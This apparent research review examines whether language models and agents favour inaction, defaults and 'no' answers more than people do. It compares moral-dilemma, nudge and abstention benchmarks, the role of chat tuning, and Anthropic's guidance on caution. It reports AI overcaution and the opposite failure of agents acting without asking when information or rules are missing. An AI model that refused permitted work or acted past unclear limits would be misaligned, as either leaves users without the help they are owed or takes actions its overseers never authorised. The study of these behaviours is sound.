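When only some of the people in the data are new to a decision, the model will copy a mixture of beginners and experienced people unless the records distinguish them. For example, a model trained on both groups in Dhar's practice experiment would defer less often than the unpracticed students and more often than the practiced ones.

With an unprecedented decision, there are no human frequencies to match. Let $d(s)$ be the share of the training data that comes from situation $s$, $p(a \mid s)$ how often people take action $a$ there, and $q(a \mid s)$ the model's probability for that action. The total loss is

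$$L = \sum_s d(s)\left[-\sum_a p(a \mid s) \ln q(a \mid s)\right].$$

If a situation never occurs in the data, its frequency $d(s)$ is zero and it adds nothing to the loss, so a model that always defers there can have the same loss as one that always acts. If nobody has ever faced the decision, even the human choice probability $p(a \mid s)$ is undefined, so it isn't clear what copying humans would mean.

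When the model faces a new kind of decision, what it does depends on how it extends the patterns it has learned. Suppose that in all the training data, the important decisions were also hard to reverse, and people often put them off. One model might learn to defer when a decision is important, and another to defer when it is hard to reverse. They would make identical predictions about every recorded case. If they faced a new decision that was important but easy to reverse, the first would wait and the second would act.

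A change of surroundings can cause inaction that isn't in the training data. When Chen and colleagues moved a robot hand from a simulation to the real world, idling appeared in 90 percent of its failures, although its training data came from an expert program and contained no pauses. But a change of surroundings can also have the opposite effect. When Codevilla and colleagues tested the model trained on 10 hours of driving in an empty new town with familiar weather, it hit something in 21 percent of trips and ran out of time in 13 percent.

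Even the random seed can matter. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models on the same data, changing only the seed, then tested them in dense traffic in a new town and new weather. One crashed into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. In Cowling's study, four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 runs.

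Better scores on human data don't reliably fix this. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which required it to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. When they also trained it to predict the number of presses, it became more accurate on expert recordings it hadn't seen. But on the robot's own attempts, its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. They attribute this to the narrow range of histories in the training data, since experts rarely make mistakes and then recover from them.

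An imitator facing an unprecedented decision could therefore wait, as a shopper torn between two laptops might, or act, as a goalkeeper might by diving for a penalty. People do both, and the log loss gives no reason to extend one pattern rather than the other to a new decision.

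## Do language models favor inaction and defaults, and more than people do?

Many language models favor inaction and defaults. In the few studies that gave people and models the same task, the models favored inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did and kept defaults more often. But models differ widely, and one clearly leans toward action. Part of the apparent preference for inaction may also be a tendency to answer "no."

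### The same dilemmas for people and models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four chat-tuned models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In their first study, the models and 285 Americans from a representative sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine as conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

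In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Avoiding rule-breaking alone would not explain this, because it would favor inaction only when acting meant breaking a rule, such as by lying or killing.

The clearest numbers come from choices about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Someone who cares only about the outcome would choose altruism equally often in both cases, and would therefore choose inaction half the time if the cases were equally common. On that basis, people chose inaction about half the time and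 the models about 75 percent of the time.

A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of questions and found that the models also leaned toward answering "no", whether that meant acting or not. For example, suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. It also can't be explained by a preference for inaction, because the second "no" means leaving the call.

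The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The two wordings moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also favored inaction in these conflicts, but Dolan reports that people showed neither bias.

People had no clear bias in the everyday conflicts, so "amplified" is not quite the right word for what the models did there. A system that copied these participants' choices accurately would have had no clear bias either. A fourth study, which compared base and chat-tuned models, suggests that the models' bias comes from later training.

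### The injured deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver says to. In the paired version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects.

"No" means inaction both times, but the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. The benchmark classifies each pair of answers like this:

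| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Consistent, in favor of killing the deer |
| No | Yes | Consistent, against killing the deer |

These are the results for eight models, as percentages of the dilemmas. A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training.

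| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the models in each pair may also differ in training.

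A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions in 25 percent of pairs and "yes" to both in another 25 percent, so only a clear gap between the two columns suggests a preference for inaction. Seven of the eight models show more omission bias than action bias, though the gap is small for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission bias and a marked action bias.

Lee and colleagues tested five more models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6 said "no" to both questions in 18 to 25 percent of pairs and almost never said "yes" to both. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 said "yes" to both slightly more often than "no" to both (9 versus 6 percent for GPT-4o, 15 versus 12 percent for Grok 4.3), but these differences could be due to chance.

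The result for GPT-4o is surprising because it was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues had found a preference for inaction. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o. One test doesn't reliably measure how passive a model is in general.

The benchmark also concentrates on hard cases. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had a language model answer each one as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least two philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. Across the eight models, omission bias averaged 30 percent on the selected pairs but 17 percent on a random sample of all 657. No people answered the questions, so the benchmark can't show whether models favor inaction more than people do.

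### Prompts that help, and what they do instead

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. These are the averages for the eight models:

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
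| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8, so consistency rose by only 8 points. Stating a principle first also raised action bias, and its effect on omission bias differed greatly between models. Omission bias rose from 49 to 90 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, while the average for the other seven models fell from 27 to 11 percent.

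The last two prompts made things worse. With the last one, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 6 to 68 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that models asked for a tentative answer tend to give a cautious one and then justify it.

They also examined 517 pairs in which a model had answered "no" twice when answering directly. When the models thought step by step, their answers became consistent in 270 of these pairs, stayed "no" twice in 174 and changed to "yes" twice in 73. Moral principles appeared in the reasoning for about 61 percent of the pairs that became consistent and 62 percent of those that changed to "yes" twice, compared with 45 percent of those that didn't change. Reasoning about principles seems to go with changing an answer, but it doesn't reliably make the two answers consistent.

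### Does the wording produce these results?

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how easily wording can mislead researchers. They repeated an earlier test in which Llama 2 must choose who survives when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The original results had suggested nine preferences, including one for taking action. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of these preferences reversed, and the model nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer. In the original test, the victims' features were also unevenly distributed between the two labels, so a bias toward one label could look like a moral preference.

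Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, but the objection applies to any test that asks a question in only one way. Paired framing answers part of it. If a model says "no" to both deer questions, we know that its answers don't come from a stable view about whether the deer should die. But they could still come from a lean toward "no." To separate that from a preference for inaction, researchers need four questions:

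| What happens by default | Question | Answer that means inaction |
|---|---|---|
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you have your friend kill it? | No |
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you leave it as it is? | Yes |
| Your friend kills the deer | Will you stop your friend? | No |
| Your friend kills the deer | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes |

A model that favors inaction would answer no, yes, no, yes, while one that leans toward "no" would answer "no" all four times. Cheung and colleagues reversed their questions in a similar way, so a lean toward "no" is less likely to explain their evidence for a preference for inaction than it is to explain the benchmark results.

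It isn't clear how general the lean toward "no" is. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models classify legal texts and concluded that in English they lean toward "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Braun's own counts suggest otherwise. A respondent who is asked both "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" and answers consistently will say "no" half the time. The five models said "no" to between 35 and 51 percent of these questions, so four of them leaned toward "yes." All five rejected the suggested classification more often than when they chose between two neutral labels, whether rejecting it meant saying "yes" or "no."

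*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough study of wording and has the newest models. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying whether the question said "approve" or "oppose," which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

The newer models' biases were large but had different sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" every time. A lean toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a lean toward the answer printed second accounted for −0.21. On the benchmark, the same model said "no" to both questions in 18 percent of pairs, but that result is now harder to interpret because the model may have been responding to the word.

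GPT-5.6-Luna barely leaned toward either word, but it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were only A and B (0.42 on the same scale). On questions like those about the deer, where "yes" always means acting, that tendency would look like action bias. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases when it reasoned at length. These results don't directly measure a preference for inaction, because Huang didn't sort the answers by whether they required action.

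Huang also avoided the problem by having the models write what they would do in their own words, then having separate models classify the decisions. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both had scored. None of these studies asked the paired deer questions this way, though doing so would remove the word "no" from the measurement.

### Defaults in a game and in a shop

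Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding unknown numbers of different kinds of prizes, which are worth different amounts. The player loses 2 points each time they check how many of one kind of prize a basket holds. In half of the games, the player can first accept a default, which is always the basket with the most prizes.

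Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were much more sensitive than people to defaults and other nudges. Reasoning step by step or seeing examples of human play didn't remove the difference. When offered a default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned an average of exactly 179.54 points per game, as we would expect if they accepted it every time.

Following the default was a good policy in this game. People averaged about 175 points when there was a default, slightly less than these four models, though the difference could be due to chance. Without a default, people averaged 161 and GPT-4o mini only 143, partly because it used up points looking at so many cells. The game therefore shows that models follow a helpful default more readily than people do. A game with a poor basket as the default would be a better test of bias.

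Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested six models that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, using 3,600 shopping trips. On each trip, the agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and coffee. On some trips, the shop had preselected one product in each pair. Each product was preselected equally often, so any difference in the products' own appeal canceled out.

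Without a default, agents picked the researchers' target product 50 percent of the time. When the target was preselected, they picked it about 92 percent of the time with reasoning turned off and 86 percent with reasoning set to high. If agents keep a preselected product 92 percent of the time, they choose it only 8 percent of the time when the other product is preselected. That is a difference of 84 points, or 72 with high reasoning. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average difference of 27 points for people making yes-or-no choices, though in very different settings. Halimeh and colleagues also report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original shopping experiment, which their study adapted.

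The effect of reasoning varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, about the rate expected by chance. The smaller models generally followed defaults more than the larger ones.

Keeping the preselected products may not have been a mistake, because the user had asked for six products without mentioning taste, budget or diet, which gave the agents little reason to change the selection. A preselected product can also look like a recommendation, and the agents followed recommendations even more than defaults. When the shop said a product had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with reasoning. A more informative test would have the user ask for the cheapest coffee and the shop preselect an expensive one.

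### Asking models to imitate human inertia

A model can also predict that people will stick with the status quo without favoring it itself. For example, it might correctly predict that an employee will keep an old health plan, then advise the employee to switch.

Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied this kind of prediction in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. A chatbot first gave each of 1,100 people one of three problems from Samuelson and Zeckhauser. After a simple conversation, 51 percent chose to spend 60 percent of the safety budget on cars when that was the current split, compared with 14 percent when the current split was even. In the job problem, 70 percent chose the more prestigious college when they already worked there, compared with 53 percent when they worked at the other one.

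Pilli and Nallur report no status quo bias in the investment problem, but their figures conflict. In their table, 74 percent chose the moderate-risk investment when it was the current investment and 22 percent chose it when the other investment was, which would be the largest effect of the three. Their statistical model showed no effect, so the two investments may be swapped in one condition of the table.

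They then gave language models each participant's age, sex, country and conversation up to the decision, and asked what that person would choose. They report that models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced the human biases precisely. In a companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), they found that GPT-4 models matched people better than GPT-5 and several openly available models did.

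The instructions ranged from telling the model that it was a participant in a research study to telling it to be highly susceptible to status quo bias and to avoid overthinking, so some of them revealed the expected result. The three problems have also been in print since 1988, so the models had probably learned about that result during training. These experiments are useful to researchers who want to simulate people, but they reveal little about what the same models would choose or recommend when not asked to act like a human.

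### Which models, and which questions, are missing?

Most of the direct comparisons with people involve old models:

| Test | Models | Released | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction in moral and everyday dilemmas | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | 2023–2024 | Same questions |
| Inaction in 218 paired dilemmas | 13 models, from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3 | 2024–2026 | None |
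| Defaults in the basket game | 8 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini | 2023–2025 | Same game |
| Defaults in the online shop | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three smaller models | 2025–2026 | Earlier experiment |
| Predicting human status quo bias | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and others | 2025 | Same problems |
| Wording of moral questions | 10 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna | 2025–2026 | None |

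The finding that models favor inaction more than people do therefore rests on four models that were more than two years old by December 2026. More recent evidence shows that newer models can still follow defaults closely. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

The studies also didn't vary how new the decisions were, and several reused published dilemmas and problems that may have been in the models' training data. The results therefore can't show whether a model becomes more passive when a decision is unfamiliar.

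Choice deferral is also missing from these studies, partly because researchers designed them to exclude it. Lee and colleagues told the models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. The shopping agents had to pick exactly one product in each category. When Oh and Demberg repeated the original self-driving car test, about 20 percent of Llama 2's replies chose neither case, and they left those replies out of the analysis. Some of the replies they discarded as invalid stated that the model could not choose because people would die either way. A study of deferral would count those replies.

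Researchers could easily adapt Tversky and Shafir's experiment by offering a model one CD player or two and letting it choose to wait. But the effect in people is in doubt, so a model that waited more often when offered two players might be reproducing what psychologists wrote about people in the 1990s rather than what people do.

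## Do these tendencies come from human data or from later training?

The best evidence suggests that later training produces the preference for inaction in moral dilemmas and the tendency to answer "no." It doesn't settle where status quo bias and default effects in models come from. The source matters because a chatbot's passivity is evidence about imitation only if the model was already passive before later training, when it had only learned to predict human text.

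### Three versions of Llama

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared the base model of Llama 3.1, the chat-tuned model, and Centaur, a version trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat-tuned model strongly favored inaction and leaned toward answering "no," while the other two did neither.

Centaur is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, written out as text. It usually predicts people's responses better than the original Llama does. In one test, participants repeatedly chose between two options to find treasure, in a story about magic carpets. Centaur had been trained on the same task, but only in a version about spaceships. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 60 percent (log loss 0.51), compared with 53 percent for Llama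 (0.63) and 54 percent for a psychological model built for this kind of task (0.61).

Centaur may have succeeded partly by relying on patterns in each person's earlier answers rather than by understanding the task, much as the driving models relied on the previous action. When other researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still generally beat the psychological models.

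Centaur makes the comparison more convincing for two reasons. First, if further training of any kind made models passive, Centaur should have become passive too. Second, base models often answer direct questions erratically, so a base model might show no preference for inaction because its answers are close to random. This is less likely for Centaur, which was trained extensively to answer questions from experiments.

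Still, this evidence comes from one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" come from tuning for chatbot use. The result may also depend on the test. On the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the larger chat-tuned Llama 3.1 showed only a little omission bias, unlike the smaller one. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the bias appears during tuning. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison with GPT-4o or Claude, because the developers haven't released the base models.

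The study also can't show which part of chat tuning is responsible, since it compares models only before and after the whole process. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behavior. Developers often do this by having people rate a model's answers. Someone who rates a single answer can't see that the model would have given the opposite advice to a differently worded question, so raters could easily miss such a bias.

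### Chat tuning makes models less like people

If chat tuning adds habits that people don't have, it should make a model worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that it does. They collected transcripts of hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability each model gave to people's actual responses.

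Base models predicted human behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average loss of fit from tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those tuned to reason. But in the Chinese model family Qwen, the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted people better than older ones. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports the average loss by subject, from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for experiments on language.

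Overconfidence alone does not explain why tuned models fit people's choices worse than the base model does. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, but Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often, which overconfidence alone would not cause. Training a base model further does not always worsen its fit, since Centaur's fit improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data.

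*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reports a similar result for bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds. Across 120 pairs of base and tuned models and more than 10,000 human decisions, the base model was the better predictor of people's choices nearly ten times as often as the tuned model. The tuned model predicted better in settings where people were more likely to follow normative theory.

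These two studies support the idea that chat tuning moves models away from human behavior, but they don't show that it moves them toward inaction. Binz and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-like biases disappeared from models with more extensive tuning. Chat tuning may therefore remove some human biases while adding or strengthening others, which would fit Cheung and colleagues' earlier studies.

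Binz and colleagues also found that telling a model details about a participant, such as age, gender and nationality, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's behavior. Pilli and Nallur included similar details when they asked models to predict human status quo bias, so those details may have contributed little to how well the models matched the averages.

### What happened when researchers swapped the tuning data

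In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used two small base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases.

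Itzhak and colleagues found that models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. They conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text.

Their list includes status quo bias but not omission bias, a lean toward "no" or choice deferral. To score each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score for status quo bias means that the model favored the existing state. These are the status quo scores for all 12 models:

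| Base model | Tuning data | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The status quo bias scores don't vary consistently with either the base model or the tuning data. With OLMo and Tulu-2, changing only the random seed turned a strong preference for change into a preference for the status quo. The version of T5 that its developers tuned on Flan scored 0.86, far above any of the three runs meant to approximate it. The general conclusion about 32 biases is therefore very weak evidence about where status quo bias comes from.

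For loss aversion, one of the proposed causes of status quo bias, the tuning data seem to matter more than the base model. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 had positive scores, from 0.02 to 0.31. Of the six tuned on Flan, only one scored above zero, at 0.01. This could be a coincidence, since a few of the 32 biases are likely to match the tuning data by chance.

The Llama comparison and the swapping experiment don't really conflict, because Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias was present before chat tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues asked why tuned models differ from each other. Suppose that tuning on any dataset adds 0.50 to a model's bias score, and that the base model contributes 0.05 in one family and 0.10 in another. The tuned models will score 0.55 and 0.60, whichever data they were tuned on, so they will group by base model even though tuning produced nearly all of the bias.

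Something like this happened with one bias in the experiment, a tendency to judge arguments by their believability instead of their logic. On one measure of it, tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that tuning brings out a hidden bias left by pretraining. The Llama comparison can't rule out that Llama's omission bias arose in the same way, from a reluctance to act that the base model had learned from human writing but didn't show in its answers.

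Itzhak and colleagues trained their models on example answers, while Maier's explanation concerns training on people's ratings of answers. If training on ratings makes models passive, swapping one set of example answers for another would not reveal it.

### Can a model pick up a bias by reading about it?

Human data could also bias a model indirectly, through what people write about human behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this by giving reports of human choices to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, both chat-tuned models. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth the same. They also said people had been found to prefer, for example, 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas.

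That choice is no evidence of which currency people like, because 12 is more than 11. Yet when the models chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid in either, they favored the sure payment more when it was in Tenits. In every run, GPT-4o inferred that people liked Tenits better.

The effect was about as strong as when people really had given up money for one of the currencies, by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In that version, 37.5 percent of runs followed people's taste when doing so cost nothing, and 17 percent did when it halved the expected winnings. A model could make the same mistake with records of people who keep what they have. For example, if a company offers only one health plan, all its employees staying with it doesn't show that they like it.

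Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested whether models would adopt a bias from papers that describe it as a bias. They showed the models the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion and offered them coin tosses that could win or lose money. With no abstract, GPT-4o acted as if losses counted 1.09 times as much as gains. This ratio was 1.79 after an abstract that reported a ratio of 1.96 for people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen2.5's ratio was also higher after the first of these abstracts than after the second, but the difference was smaller (1.17 versus 1.05).

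These results are weaker than they look, because the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided. A model that behaved like the people described in the abstract may just have been following that instruction. A separate experiment gave the models invented results without that instruction, and they still became more loss averse when they read that people were. They responded about as strongly to an experiment with 43 participants as to one with 10,583.

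All of this happened through prompts, so it doesn't show that training on the same papers would have a lasting effect. Some evidence suggests that training on descriptions can change behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a 2026 study by Tice and others in which training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. But those documents were about AI systems, and a model may be less likely to imitate a description of how people behave.

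Research papers are also a small part of a model's training text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to repeat the most frequent patterns in that text. If papers on omission bias had a strong effect by themselves, the base version of Llama 3.1 should have shown the bias too, since it learned from the same text as the chat-tuned version.

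### Caution that developers add on purpose

Developers also want some caution in their models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic is moving away from training Claude to follow a list of principles and toward teaching it the reasons behind them, so that it can use judgment in new situations.

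Several passages favor holding back. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested than for those it was told to take. In the document's analogy, a financial advisor who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. Claude should also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and consider how reversible a possible harm is. If Anthropic asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, partly because doing nothing is "rarely going to be harmful."

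The constitution also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to cause with its help. In 2004, Baron and Ritov found a similar pattern in people, who responded more to whether harm was direct than to whether anyone had moved. But Anthropic wrote down and defended this standard, so a model that follows it hasn't necessarily copied a human bias.

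In other passages, Anthropic discourages inaction. It tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because refusing can deprive people of useful information or leave legitimate work undone. It also considers deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy a failure of honesty. Anthropic is therefore asking Claude to be cautious in some circumstances, not to prefer inaction in general.

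This makes it harder to tell where a model's inaction comes from. Suppose Claude is fixing a bug, notices some old files that look useless and leaves them alone. It might be following the higher standard for unrequested actions or repeating a habit it learned from programmers who do the same, and its behavior would look the same in both cases.

Nothing in these passages would justify answering "no" to both versions of the question about the roommate and the phone call, because those answers contradict each other. A model that does this is misapplying the intended caution, although its habit of saying "no" could be a side effect of training it to refuse harmful requests. The 2026 constitution can't have caused the bias that Cheung and colleagues found in Claude 3.5, because Anthropic released that model in 2024.

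## Would copied human caution make an AI safer in unprecedented situations?

Copied caution would help in some unprecedented situations, mainly those where doing nothing is harmless for a while and the system can reach someone able to decide. In others, it could do as much damage as a rash act. Current models often fail to recognize when they should stop, and a general tendency toward inaction is a poor substitute for that ability.

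### Do models hold back when they should?

Researchers say a model abstains when it declines to answer or act, or asks for help first. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, the model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. A good reply points out that the weight is missing or asks for it.

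The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never on one set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did little better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models gave more correct answers than the models they were built on, but their abstention fell by 24 percent on average. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not state this in their output.

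Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Llama 3.1 through several stages of later training. Learning from example answers and from people's preferences improved abstention in most scenarios but worsened it when the context lacked a key detail. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches a model to answer even when no such answer exists.

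*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 83 participants who judged whether math and common-sense questions could be answered. All the models tested abstained less accurately than the participants. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because they had to say outright whether each question was answerable, while the models were only warned that information might be missing. The models were also fairly small.

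Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four models to stop reasoning once they detected a gap, which improved abstention by 14.7 percent on average. It's less clear that such training would help in an unprecedented situation. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites work by Zhou and others that used reinforcement learning to train models to abstain, but the training generalized only partly to questions unlike those the models were trained on.

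### When do working agents stop and ask?

An agent that books flights or edits files can do damage before anyone reads its answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and hold back on the other, which has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that makes it wrong to go ahead. On average, the agents carried out 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and held back on 59.1 percent of those they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, while an agent that acted at random would do so in at most 25 percent.

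GPT-4o came last, although it had favored inaction in the moral dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used. The agents were also no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. When the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already seen it in 74 percent of failures.

Robot planning models show the same weakness. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave these models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model held back on 39 percent. A better prompt raised one planner's score from 16.5 to 93.6 percent, but a planner that refused every instruction would score 100 percent on this test.

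Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed information from 48 computer tasks to see whether agents would ask for it. They combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. These are the percentages of runs that finished the task, kept to its rules, and did both:

| What the instructions left out | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both |
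|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| The rules | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The last row overstates the agents' failure, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it hasn't seen. But the agents could have asked what they were allowed to do, and they rarely did. Across all the incomplete tasks, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness (the software around the model) and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. How cautious an agent seems can therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

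An AI that asks questions more often doesn't always ask good ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model passed 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about something the user had already said. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks often levels off or falls as a model asks more questions.

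*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 percent) or get approval (11 percent). A Claude model classified these reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The pauses are also weak evidence of what an AI would copy from humans, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask.

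### The case for copied caution

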